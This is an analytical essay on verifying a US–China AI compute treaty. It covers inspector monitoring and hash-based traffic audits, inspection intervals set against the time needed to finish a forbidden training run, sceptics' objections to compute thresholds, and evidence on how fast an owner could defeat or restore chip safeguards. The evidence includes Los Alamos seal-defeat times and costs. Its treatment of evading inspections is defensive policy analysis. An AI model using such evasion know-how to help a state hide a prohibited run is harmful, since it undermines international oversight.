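The draft treaty allows for inspectors in the building, cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Cankaya adds radio and sound sensors, in case the owner tries to get data out without using the monitored cables. The sensors would send the inspectors nothing except an alarm. Neither work gives detection times, but they follow roughly from how often each check would run:

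| Check | What it would reveal | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and cameras | Chips leaving, or people and tools reaching the servers without permission | Minutes |
| Radio and sound sensors | Data leaving by a hidden route | Minutes |
| Power and heat meters | Chips running when they should be off | Minutes |
| Devices that record network traffic | Gaps in the record | Minutes |
| Audit of a sample of the traffic | Work that doesn't match the owner's log | A day, if audits are daily |
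| Random inspection of parts | Broken seals, swapped or altered devices | Days to months |
| Updated register | Missing chips | Up to 90 days |

Inspectors can learn little from power readings about what a chip is computing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such readings could distinguish training from other work when a state is trying to deceive the inspectors. The readings are more useful for checking chips that should be off. Under the draft, owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors can't verify, and the inspectors would keep checking that those chips stayed off.

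Before any run above 10^22 FLOP starts, the owner would have to show the inspectors the training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips. Chips exchange far more data during training than when they answer users' requests with a finished model. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Such a group could answer requests but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. To train on a million chips, an owner would have to reconnect about 7,800 groups in front of the cameras.

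### Checking the network traffic

Guards can't see what a chip is computing, and a class break that worked through software might leave nothing for them to see. Cankaya's design therefore keeps a record of the traffic:

1. Devices called network taps copy everything that enters or leaves a group of chips.
2. The taps convert the traffic into hashes, fingerprints like those in Shavit's scheme, and send only these to the inspectors.
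3. The owner keeps the full traffic, or a way to reproduce it, and a log of what each part was for.
4. The inspectors later choose hashes at random. The owner feeds the matching traffic into an isolated set of computers in the same building, which repeat the computation and compare the result with the log.
5. The owner, the inspectors and a third party each trust a different one of these computers, and all the computers have to agree before a result leaves the room.

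A group might contain a few hundred chips. It would take 300 H100s alone about 150 years to complete the Grok 4 training run, so a cheater would have to connect many groups, and the traffic between them would cross the taps. Inspectors would notice missing hashes almost immediately, but they would catch a false log entry only if a sample happened to include it.

Cankaya works through an audit of 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. The owner would use 100 of the chips to produce cryptographic proofs for about 11,000 requests, instead of sending those requests to the isolated computers. If none of the proofs failed, the inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the day's requests had broken the rules. These figures are for a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Cankaya estimates that a model a hundred times larger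 would need ten times as many chips for the same assurance.

The audit only checks work that appears in the owner's records. To find work that the owner left out, inspectors would compare the chips' capacity with the amount of work recorded. Cankaya says other researchers are still developing this method.

Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya wants to use mostly off-the-shelf parts that could go into existing data centres within weeks or months, but describes the design as a working draft and asks experts to find its faults. How to install the taps securely and how to power them are open questions.

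### A million chips and a one-day interval

Suppose the inspectors always notice tampering within a day, so I = 1. If the owner can free every chip overnight, V is zero, and the breakout fails if:

1 + L < H ÷ (N × a × u)

For a million H100s and the Grok 4 run, the right-hand side is 16.5 days at 35 per cent of full speed, so the response has to take less than 15.5 days.

The draft treaty assumes chips that are busy half the time but use less precise arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast. That is nearly three times the rate used so far, and at that rate a million chips would finish the run in 5.8 days.

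| Time until someone notices | Longest response that stops a million chips, at 35 per cent | The same at the draft's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | None | None |
| 7 days | 9.5 days | None |
| 1 day | 15.5 days | 4.8 days |
| 1 hour | 16.5 days | 5.8 days |

Quarterly visits are too infrequent to stop the run, but daily checks make it possible. Hourly checks gain less than one day more, because the response takes up almost all the remaining time.

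The draft's deadlines are much shorter than the 30 days assumed so far. A state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, which is half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an explanation. If the inspectors noticed the tampering on day 1, the explanation would be due on day 6. By then the chips would have finished more than a third of the run if they worked at 35 per cent of full speed, and all of it if they worked at the draft's pace.

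The treaty body could order the chips shut off sooner, but the United States and China could each veto its decisions, including decisions against itself. After such a veto, the draft would let other states act without the body's approval, with force as a last resort.

Inspectors also have to decide whether an alarm is real. Cankaya notes that a hash might fail to match because of cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. If inspectors dismiss such failures as faults, they could miss cheating, but if they treat each one as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya wants both sides to measure the normal rate of false alarms beforehand and agree on how to investigate, but doesn't propose a procedure. More frequent checks would also produce more alarms to investigate, which could slow the response.

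The draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP is far too low for inspectors to enforce by stopping a run in progress. At the draft's pace, a million H100s would reach it in 17 minutes, if they could split such a small run efficiently, and 10,000 would reach it in 28 hours. Only measures that prevent a run from starting would work, such as approving the code, slowing the connections or switching the chips off. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, so a single run slightly above it might do little harm.

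### If the state expels the inspectors

Scher and colleagues consider the objection that their plan is too permissive, because a state that openly broke the treaty would already have all its chips. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues reply that dismantling would deprive the world of the benefits of existing AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules would be enough.

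Slow connections between groups of chips could delay a run even after the state has expelled the guards. If reconnecting the groups took two weeks, other governments would have about a month to stop a million chips. Gathering the chips also lets those governments know where they are, which would make them easier to disable.

### Secrecy and cost

Owners would have foreign inspectors in buildings full of trade secrets, customer data and perhaps military work. Scher and colleagues point out that the American nuclear regulator already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant, but those inspectors work for the plant's own government. Under the 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could continuously monitor the perimeter of former missile factories and weigh or X-ray vehicles that left, but they could not enter the factories.

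In Cankaya's design, only hashes and audit results leave the data centre. The owner can check this because they receive a copy of everything the inspectors' devices send. The isolated computers remain a risk because they handle model weights and customer data, and Cankaya thinks even a leak of a few bits could matter. But there are far fewer of them than AI chips, so the owner can guard them much more strictly.

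The draft would let intelligence agencies and armed forces accept more automated monitoring and fewer foreign inspectors. The draft acknowledges that this could make the treaty look unfair. This arrangement would also weaken monitoring at the sites where a state could most easily hide a forbidden run.

Cankaya expects owners and governments to accept a system that costs less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. These figures are targets, and Cankaya does not estimate the actual cost. At the draft's 2025 price, a million H100s would cost about $31 billion, so monitoring them would have to cost less than $3.1 billion, and ideally less than $310 million.

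Staffing would be expensive. Keeping two inspectors on duty day and night takes about ten people per site, so Baker's estimate of 100 to 1,000 large data centres would require 1,000 to 10,000 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280. The 16-chip limit would add many smaller sites unless their owners moved the chips.

### Chips that nobody declared

Scher and colleagues concede that secret projects using undeclared chips are a significant challenge. They think governments could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about a site with 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. At the draft's pace, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could exceed the 10^24 limit in 12 days.

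Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips. Under the draft, inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility. To find chips already sold, governments would use sales records, interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, who could get asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues reject monitoring only new chips, even though these will soon outnumber the old ones, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total.

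If a site looked suspicious, the treaty's council could call a challenge inspection, and the host state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another member state could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each state would have to accept up to 20 challenge inspections a year. But the council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, could act only unanimously, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Both would continue to gather their own intelligence, and the draft treaty forbids them from interfering with each other's satellites and other remote surveillance.

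Some countries might never join the treaty. MIRI argues that a coalition could still deter and detect forbidden projects there if it controlled the supply of advanced chips, the factories that make them, and access to cloud computing.

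## The case that no inspection interval can be relied on

Periodic inspections, expiring licences and permanent guards all need a FLOP limit worth enforcing, chips that inspectors know about, and governments that will believe a finding before the training run ends. Sceptics doubt all three, but the doubts are not equally damaging. If the limit is hard to set, the safe inspection interval shrinks over time but still exists. If an owner can train on chips that nobody watches, no inspection interval is short enough. If governments argue for months over a finding, inspections may still work against an owner with 100,000 chips but not against one with a million.

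### Whether anyone can set the limit

Hooker (2024) objects to the limit itself. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed number of FLOP is a poor guide to which models are dangerous. She criticizes the American order's threshold of 10^26 and the EU's of 10^25, which trigger reporting duties, not inspections, and points out that neither government justified its number.

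Hooker's main evidence is that small models now often beat much larger ones. Llama-3, with 8 billion weights, easily outperformed Falcon, with 180 billion. Among models with up to 13 billion weights, the best score on a public leaderboard rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Developers achieved this partly by using cleaner data and by training small models on text that larger ones had written. These comparisons show that size is a weak guide to ability, but they measure size in weights, not FLOP, and a small model can use a lot of computing if its developer trains it on enough text.

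Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. The known scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's size and training to its performance, reliably predict only how well the model will guess the next word of a text. The American order set a lower limit of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequences. One such model soon exceeded that limit by a factor of six without, in her view, posing a clearly different risk from earlier models.

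Suppose governments set H, the limit in the timing argument, at the size of the Grok 4 run because they consider a model of that ability dangerous. If better methods later produce the same ability with half the FLOP, the longest safe interval for 100,000 H100s falls from 135 days to 53, as it would if the owner doubled the number of chips. Once the run takes less than about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the chips can finish it before a 30-day response is complete, so no interval is safe. Hooker's objection therefore implies that every interval eventually becomes unsafe, though governments can delay this by lowering the limit or the cap on chips.

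Hooker's point about gains made after training is more serious. A finished model can perform better if it works through a problem in steps, produces many answers and picks the best, or searches for information. Hooker cites an estimate that some of these techniques bring a gain of between five and twenty times, and none of them adds to the training FLOP. If dangerous abilities came mainly from running lawful models for longer, inspectors would have no prohibited run to catch, and the timing argument would fail.

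The evidence for this is mixed. The newsletter Transformer reported estimates by Epoch AI that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less computing than its predecessor in pretraining, the long first stage of training. Epoch's researchers expected the upward trend to resume with GPT-6. Ansari found no comprehensive framework for governing the computing that models use after training.

Hooker proposes a relative limit, under which regulators would each year examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of models, ranked on several measures of risk. The EU similarly defines the risk of poverty relative to median income. This could work for reporting, but inspectors need to know the limit before a training run starts, and nobody can rank a model that doesn't exist yet. A relative limit would also rise as the leading developers improved, while a treaty meant to hold back a particular ability would have to lower its limit.

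### Whether anyone can see the run

Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, describes AI as a set of applications of ordinary computing rather than a separate thing to govern. These applications depend on devices, networks, data and software all over the world, so governing AI would require control of chips, cloud providers, data, software and the internet together. No state has authority over all of them. According to Ansari, Mueller calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and considers total control of it unrealistic at best. Ansari regards this as the strongest sceptical position.

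Mueller's argument covers everything called AI, while a treaty on training runs covers much less. Frontier training, unlike most computing, needs thousands of specialised chips working on one job for months. His argument would be stronger if that changed, for instance if the methods that have trained small models over the internet could train frontier models. An owner could also split a run among several cloud providers, each of which would see only a harmless fragment. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, could in theory be hidden as 58 separate jobs. In a peer-to-peer run, where many participants contribute their own chips, a regulator would have no single operator to order to stop.

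If frontier training could be spread like this, the timing argument would fail, because checking registered chips more often would not affect a run on unregistered ones. Ansari thinks frontier runs could become much harder to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. Until then, the objection weakens the argument only to the extent that unregistered chips exist.

Mueller also warns that, even if controls worked, restricting the whole digital ecosystem would harm free expression, competition and innovation. A treaty body that looked for small, scattered jobs would need to monitor far more computing than one that watched only large data centres.

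### Whether anyone will trust the finding in time

In early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article in War on the Rocks, points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each government had made a political judgment about how much doubt to accept. The treaty the two countries signed that year didn't ban underground tests.

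The same numbers would matter for chips. Three evenly spaced visits a year would be about 122 days apart, and seven would be about 52 days apart. With a 30-day response, three visits would be enough to stop 100,000 H100s from finishing the Grok 4 run, but stopping 200,000 would take seven.

Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, considers a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each would have to declare in advance any training run on covered chips that used more than a set amount of computing. Both could continue to develop AI, and each would get warning of the other's large runs. He thinks they might accept this if neither expected a small lead to become permanent. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to sign.

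National laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical office would compare selected records with chip inventories and other monitoring data, and ask for access to a site if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would happen next.

Daley's main claim is that the problems of checking such an agreement make one another worse:

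1. Each side fears what the other could learn from the monitoring, so it restricts access.
2. With less access, inspectors are less certain that the other side is complying.
3. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the original fear.

The fear that monitoring could reveal secrets is reasonable. Records of chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing is. A government must also consider what a rival could infer from the stored data years later with better AI. Daley draws on work by the arms-control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missiles with biological weapons. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological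 agents, and inspecting it may reveal a company's secrets. Daley places AI data centres somewhere between the two.

Real uncertainty can still be exaggerated for political purposes. A state could muffle an underground nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large cavity. Opponents of a test ban emphasised how well this might work, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be and the consequences of being caught. Daley expects similar arguments about how large an undeclared run inspectors must be able to detect, and how quickly.

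He doesn't say how many days a confident finding may take. If it took three months, as Heinonen expected in Iran, any owner with more than about 180,000 H100s would finish the Grok 4 run before the finding, even if an alarm sounded on the day the run began.

More sampling wouldn't help much, because the slow part is deciding what a suspicious record means. Inspectors may need access to the work on the chips, and the owner has reasons to refuse. Unclear counting rules would cause further delay. Hooker notes that existing laws don't specify how to count FLOP when a developer combines several models or continues training one that someone else published. An accused owner could claim that two halves of a forbidden run were separate lawful runs.

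Slow findings therefore weaken the timing argument against small owners and defeat it against large ones. The feedback loop is plausible, but Daley infers it from the history of arms control and doesn't measure it. Governments can sometimes find a way around it. Under the 1987 missile treaty, for example, inspectors watched the factory gates without going inside. For AI, Daley wants monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected side verify what has left the building. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley says it is still conjecture that this would work for frontier computing against a state.

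Daley argues that a system that detects a run only after the owner has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He therefore wants chips that report during training, a fast procedure for challenging a suspicious run, and penalties such as extra inspections or loss of market access. Those penalties wouldn't switch off any chips, but a government that only wants warning can respond by speeding up its own programme. It could do that on weaker evidence than it would need to shut down a foreign data centre, so the response lag could be shorter than under a ban.

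Others doubt that even a quick, trusted finding would help. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) quotes the group's earlier argument that governments that kept to a moratorium could not enforce it on others "of sufficient size and power". The response lag for such a state would be unlimited, so even daily inspections would not be frequent enough to stop the run. The objection is weaker for companies, because their own governments can usually force them to stop, and it doesn't apply to an agreement meant only to provide warning.

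### Accepting an imperfect limit to gain time

Supporters of compute limits concede much of Hooker's case. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute thresholds are imperfect and insufficient alone, and would combine them with tests of what models can do. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (autumn 2024) defends them as a first filter because frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so dangerous new abilities would probably appear in those models first. Regulators could set the threshold just above the models they had already tested and raise it if the next generation proved safe. Testing every model instead would burden startups, and some alternative measures, such as the number of users, are available only after release.

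To account for the shift towards computing after training, the article proposes counting that computing too, or covering any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. It also argues that a company is very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a secret model and lie to its government about it. A state with its own reasons for secrecy may be less reluctant to build such a model.

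The filter argument supports Daley's agreement better than it supports a ban. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to run an unnecessary test. A ban with too low a threshold prevents the developer from building the harmless model at all, and one with too high a threshold lets a dangerous model through.

Governments can revise a limit, but they may not agree on whether to raise or lower it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 81 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 165 will exceed 10^25. Monitoring all of those runs would be a lot of work, which is a reason to raise the limit, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The Transformer article does not settle which to do. Heim and Koessler are interested in "effective compute", which adjusts the FLOP count for better algorithms, but to use it inspectors would have to know how good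 an owner's algorithms were, and owners guard those closely.

Revision can also be slow. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act allows updates to its threshold but has no automatic formula, and that such updates tend to lag behind improvements in algorithms. Under a treaty, rival governments would have to agree on every change unless the treaty included a schedule from the start.

The other defence is that the limit only has to delay AI development. In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic argued, in a passage that the Internet Governance Project quotes, that slowing AI development would probably be good if it gave people more time to deal with the consequences. If that is the aim, inspections can be useful without catching every run. If they deterred an owner from using a million declared H100s and left it with 100,000 hidden ones, the Grok 4 run would take 165 days instead of 17.

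The Internet Governance Project replies that better verification wouldn't persuade rival states to commit. It tried to promote a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and found that people knew what was needed but couldn't get governments to commit to it.

Supporters of limits who want a few more years for safety research can accept a working agreement whose inspections miss an occasional run, but MIRI can't, because it expects the first superintelligent model to cause human extinction.

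## How long it takes to defeat safeguards on thousands of chips

The dispute over inspection intervals depends heavily on how fast an owner could defeat the safeguards on a large stock of chips, and nobody has measured that. Ansari judges that tampering with thousands of chips one at a time would be implausible even for a state, while Petrie and Aarne worry that a state could exploit one flaw on all its chips. These are different kinds of attack, and the time to tamper could be anything from one night to several years depending on which is used.

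### Development and conversion

Time to tamper has two parts. During development, engineers work out how to defeat the safeguard and write down the procedure. During conversion, technicians apply it to the stock of working chips.

Inspectors may never see the development, because the engineers can do it on spare chips. Only conversion, or the visible portion of it, therefore counts towards V, the visible tampering time in the inequality. Conversion takes:

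Days = chips × hours per chip ÷ (technicians × hours that each works in a day)

If a class break uses software, or a stolen key that every chip accepts, the owner can apply it to the whole stock at once, so defeating the safeguards on 100,000 chips takes hardly longer than defeating them on one.

Defeating the safeguards can take years if each chip needs work in a specialised laboratory. If each chip takes an expert 40 hours, 200 experts working eight hours a day, every day, would need 2,500 days, or nearly seven years, for 100,000 chips. Skilled staff would be harder to find than money. If each expert had a machine costing €200,000, the machines would cost €40 million, while 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, notes that only a small number of experienced experts operate the most specialised equipment, and that a buyer without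 long experience has to hire the operator along with the machine.

Nobody knows whether a safeguard can force an owner to do laboratory work on every chip. Petrie's design puts thousands of small security blocks on each chip for this purpose. But Ansari thinks that 40,000 transistors per block leaves little room once designers add the protections that smartcards have, and that well-funded private groups could attack some of these circuits with equipment already on the market. Laboratory tools also get cheaper and easier to obtain, so a defeat that can't be repeated across thousands of chips today may become repeatable while the chips are still in use.

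### Common Criteria attack ratings

Under Common Criteria, an international standard for testing product security, independent European laboratories rate possible attacks on bank cards and similar devices with the help of ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices*. The 2025 version was not yet legally binding when it came out. Smartcards are a good comparison for governed chips because the person holding the card may be the attacker. The evaluators assume that the attacker has obtained the cards and can study them without a time limit.

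ENISA gives separate points for developing an attack and for repeating it on another card, and assumes that someone else repeats it by following the developers' written instructions. ENISA admits that rival criminals may not share their instructions, but a state or company that employed both the engineers and the technicians would not have this problem.

| Time taken | Points for developing the attack | Points for repeating it |
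|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| Over four months | 6 | 10 |

The laboratory adds points for skill, inside knowledge, the number of sample cards and equipment. Equipment that costs up to €10,000 is "standard", up to €200,000 "specialised", and above that "bespoke". If an attack scores 16 to 20 points, the card resists only attackers with basic means. If it scores 31 or more, the card counts as resistant to attackers with high potential.

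A class break can lower the score. Suppose engineers need more than a month (5 points), expert skill (5), sensitive design information (4), bespoke equipment (5) and fewer than ten samples (0) to develop a defeat, for a total of 19. If a moderately skilled technician (2) then needs specialised equipment (4) and several hours for each further device (3), the total is 28, which is a moderate rating. If the engineers instead discover a secret master key that all the devices share, ENISA's rule gives no points for repetition, so the total stays at 19 and the rating falls to basic.

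A high score still doesn't mean that defeating thousands of devices would take a long time. Developing the attack can alone earn more than the 31 points needed for the top rating, so a device could in principle get that rating even if the finished attack worked on every other copy within seconds. The scale also gives little weight to differences in time per device that would decide a breakout. An attack that takes almost a week per device scores only four points more than one that takes under an hour, but 200 technicians would need several years to defeat 100,000 chips with the slower attack and about two months with the faster one.

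The times are partly estimates. Testing a new chip from scratch takes about three person-months, and evaluators often estimate how long an attack would take to repeat instead of repeating it. The chip's developer can dispute the score, and the certification body decides if the developer and evaluators can't agree. An attack that takes five months to develop gets as many points for time as one that takes five years.

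ENISA's reasoning about when an attack is "not practical" also applies to inspections. An attack that takes a week to extract a card's key is useless if the bank cancels lost cards within days, but one that takes a year may be worthwhile if every card holds the same system-wide key. Where evaluators need a general cut-off, ENISA suggests three to five years, roughly how long it takes to replace a generation of cards. By the same reasoning, a long attack development time would protect governed chips if manufacturers replaced the safeguard before the owner's engineers had defeated it. They might manage that with firmware, but replacing the hardware would probably be too slow, since Petrie and Aarne allow roughly four to eight years to design new chips and displace the old ones.

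ENISA's limits on samples fit governed chips less well. ENISA counts an attack on a smartcard as impractical if developing it uses up 2,000 samples, or fewer if the manufacturer made only a small number. Two thousand H100s would cost about $62 million, which is a lot for a card thief but only 2 per cent of the price of 100,000 H100s.

The companion guide, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), covers devices in protective enclosures, such as payment terminals, and is the closer match for a sealed AI chip. It counts working time, with 8 hours to a day, 40 to a week and 180 to a month. Unattended machine time counts for a third, because machines can run around the clock. The longest band is anything above 180 hours, so the rating doesn't distinguish a defeat that takes five weeks of work from one that takes five years.

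### FIPS 140-3 and the ratings of safes

FIPS 140-3 is the American government's standard for cryptographic modules, the devices and software that encrypt data and protect keys. Corsec, a consultancy, summarises the standard's four levels in its guide *FIPS 140-3*. Level 1 requires production-grade components and at least one approved algorithm. Level 2 also requires that tampering leave evidence, and Level 3 that the module detect tampering and respond to it. At Level 4, the module erases its sensitive data when it detects an intrusion, according to *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* by Utimaco, which sells such modules. Utimaco also says that Level 4 is the only level designed for places where nobody can guarantee physical security.

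Laboratories test a module against a list of requirements that Schaffer (2020), in *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)*, adapts from an international standard. The security levels are qualitative, so a Level 4 certificate doesn't give the number of hours needed to defeat a module or show whether defeating a thousand would take a thousand times as long. The certificate also concerns the secrets inside the module, and an AI chip might go on computing after its keys were gone unless its designers had added automatic disabling.

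Safes do have ratings in minutes. In the American standard UL 687, the number in classes such as TL-15 and TL-30 is the net working time. According to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, the clock runs only while a tool is on the safe. The testers have the manufacturer's blueprints and can take a safe apart beforehand. A TL-30 label means that they failed to open the door, or to cut an opening through the door or front, within 30 minutes of working time.

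As with V, preparation doesn't count. Pauses don't count either, so a real break-in would take longer than the rating suggests. But the test uses a limited set of tools, and according to the scope of the standard published by Standards.ie, the TL-15 and TL-30 tests cover only the door and front face. Someone with a TL-30 safe at home could therefore attack an untested side. Classes that end in "X6" cover the body as well. The longest time in the list is 60 minutes. Even if each chip's enclosure resisted for that long, 200 technicians could open 100,000 of them in about two months.

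### The Los Alamos seal tests

By 2006, Roger Johnston and his team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had spent 15 years testing tamper-evident seals. They counted a seal as defeated only if they could remove it and reseal the item, using the original seal or a counterfeit, without being detected.

Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, studied 94 seals, most of them in widespread use, and learned how to defeat all of them. The Los Alamos National Laboratory reported defeat times from three seconds to two hours in an early round of tests, with an average of four minutes. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, analysed 198 more. The fullest results are those of Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*, which cover 393 successful attacks on 244 seals. The times are for one well-practised person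 working alone with low-tech methods, and the table gives the fastest attack on each seal:

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of defeating another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The most expensive seals cost about 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but each extra dollar added only 0.3 seconds to the defeat time on average. Some of the seals were electronic, and some had nuclear uses. At the median defeat time, 150 technicians could defeat 100,000 seals in a single eight-hour shift, using about $9,000 in supplies.

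The evidence that the attacks would have fooled inspectors is weaker than the headline suggests. For 7 per cent of the attacks, the team ran rigorous blind tests with people who used or inspected the seals, and for another 7 per cent it ran informal tests. For about half, users agreed after a demonstration or briefing that the attack would work. For the remaining 34 per cent, the team had no user to test against and relied on its own judgement. The short attack times also exclude practice, which often took much longer than devising the attack, and apply only if nobody is watching the seal.

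According to Johnston, about 60 per cent of the attacks have simple and cheap countermeasures, mostly changes to how people install and inspect the seals, and another 27 per cent have feasible but harder ones. Inspectors do better if they know the likely attacks and have practised on already defeated seals. Johnston also proposes seals that store a piece of information at installation and erase it if anyone tampers, so that the cheat has no mark to hide. The keys in the flexHEG enclosure would work in a similar way.

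The seals in these tests protected things like utility meters and containers, and the results are at least twenty years old. The tests are still evidence against any plan that puts an ordinary seal on each server and assumes that tampering would show. Under such a plan, V would be almost entirely the time needed to defeat whatever was under the seal.

### The lack of tests on AI chips

Existing AI chips offer little guidance on how long defeating safeguards would take. The H100's confidential computing protects customers who share cloud machines, but Ansari reports that it generally isn't meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

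As of April 2026, there had been no public test of an AI accelerator built to resist tampering by its owner, and no suitable chip existed to test. Ansari, in a review published that month, notes that on-chip safeguards have no working prototypes. O'Gara and colleagues, in a report from an August 2024 workshop with hardware-security researchers, describe protection against attackers with state-level resources as an open challenge. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) also list tamper protection for hardware as an unsolved problem in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*.

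A useful test would give an independent team a few hundred finished devices, time how long the team took to develop a way to defeat the safeguards, and then time ordinary technicians as they repeated it. Existing ratings rarely include that last step, which determines how long it would take to convert a whole stock of chips. Until somebody runs such a test, any figure for hours per chip is an assumption.

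### Two hundred technicians and 100,000 chips

Suppose the owner's engineers have found a way to defeat the safeguards that takes a technician four hours per chip. A technician can finish two chips in an eight-hour shift, so 200 technicians can finish 400 a day and the whole stock of 100,000 in 250 days.

The owner doesn't have to wait until the end. If each chip starts on the prohibited run as soon as it is free, the chips freed on the first day work for almost 90 days before a quarterly inspection and the last ones hardly at all. The average is 45 days. By day 90 there are 36,000 free chips, and together they have worked for:

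400 × 90² ÷ 2 = 1.62 million chip-days

An H100 at 35 per cent of full speed performs about 3 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the run has reached 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP, about a tenth of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4.

If defeating the safeguards takes 15 minutes per chip instead, which is the shortest rating a safe can get under UL 687, the same staff free 6,400 chips a day and finish the stock in 16 days. By day 90 the chips have done 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the run. The table includes other speeds and assumes that the chips stop on day 120, after a 30-day response.

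| Work per chip | Time to free 100,000 chips | Share of the run done by day 90 | Share done by day 120 | Day the run would finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 2,500 days | 1 per cent | 2 per cent | 909 |
| 4 hours | 250 days | 10 per cent | 17 per cent | 290 |
| 1 hour | 63 days | 36 per cent | 54 per cent | 197 |
| 15 minutes | 16 days | 50 per cent | 68 per cent | 173 |
| None (class break) | Overnight | 54 per cent | 73 per cent | 165 |

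A safeguard that takes 15 minutes to defeat delays this owner by only eight days compared with a class break. One that takes four hours delays the owner by 125 days, which raises the longest safe inspection interval from 135 days to 260. Designers gain little by making a safeguard somewhat slower to defeat unless they can get the work up to several hours per chip.

These figures favor the owner because they ignore some efficiency lost when chips are added to a run in progress. They also assume that every attempt succeeds. If a fifth of the chips were ruined, the owner would have 80,000 left, and even if the safeguards were defeated very quickly, the run would take 207 days instead of 165.

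In another respect, these figures favour the inspectors, because the owner could hire more than 200 technicians. Freeing 100,000 chips at four hours each takes 400,000 hours of work, which at an assumed $100 an hour would cost $40 million, just over 1 per cent of the price of the chips. With 1,000 technicians, the job takes 50 days. Hiring that many would be much harder if the work needed experts, and a large staff makes a leak more likely.

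For an owner with a much larger stock, the number of technicians limits how fast it can free chips. To finish the Grok 4 run within 120 days, it would need at least 280,000 chips and would have to free about 2,300 a day. At four hours per chip, that takes about 1,150 technicians, whom a state could probably find if the work didn't require much skill. At 15 minutes per chip, it takes 72.

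## Undoing the tampering before inspectors arrive

Technicians who can remove a chip's safeguard may also be able to put it back. If they restore every chip before each visit, inspectors will find intact seals and a complete stock, and inspecting more often won't reveal the tampering. All the safe intervals calculated so far assume that signs of tampering remain on the day of the inspection.

In the IAEA glossary, persistence time is the period in which evidence of an event stays detectable. Inspectors' chance of catching the event depends on its persistence time and on how often they do something that could reveal it. An owner can shorten the persistence time of tampering by restoring the chips. Restoration time is how long the owner needs to make the chips pass an inspection again. Notice time runs from when the owner learns of a visit until an inspector has the chips in view. Inspectors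 can only count on finding reversible tampering if the notice time is shorter than the restoration time.

### How much notice is too much

Suppose an owner has altered 100,000 chips and restoring each one takes 15 minutes. The same 200 technicians as before can restore 6,400 chips a day. When the inspectors arrive, they pick 22 chips at random.

| Notice | Chips restored | Chips still altered | Chance that the sample includes an altered chip |
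|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1,600 | 98,400 | Almost certain |
| 1 day | 6,400 | 93,600 | Almost certain |
| 1 week | 44,800 | 55,200 | Almost certain |
| 2 weeks | 89,600 | 10,400 | 91 per cent |
| 16 days | 100,000 | 0 | None |

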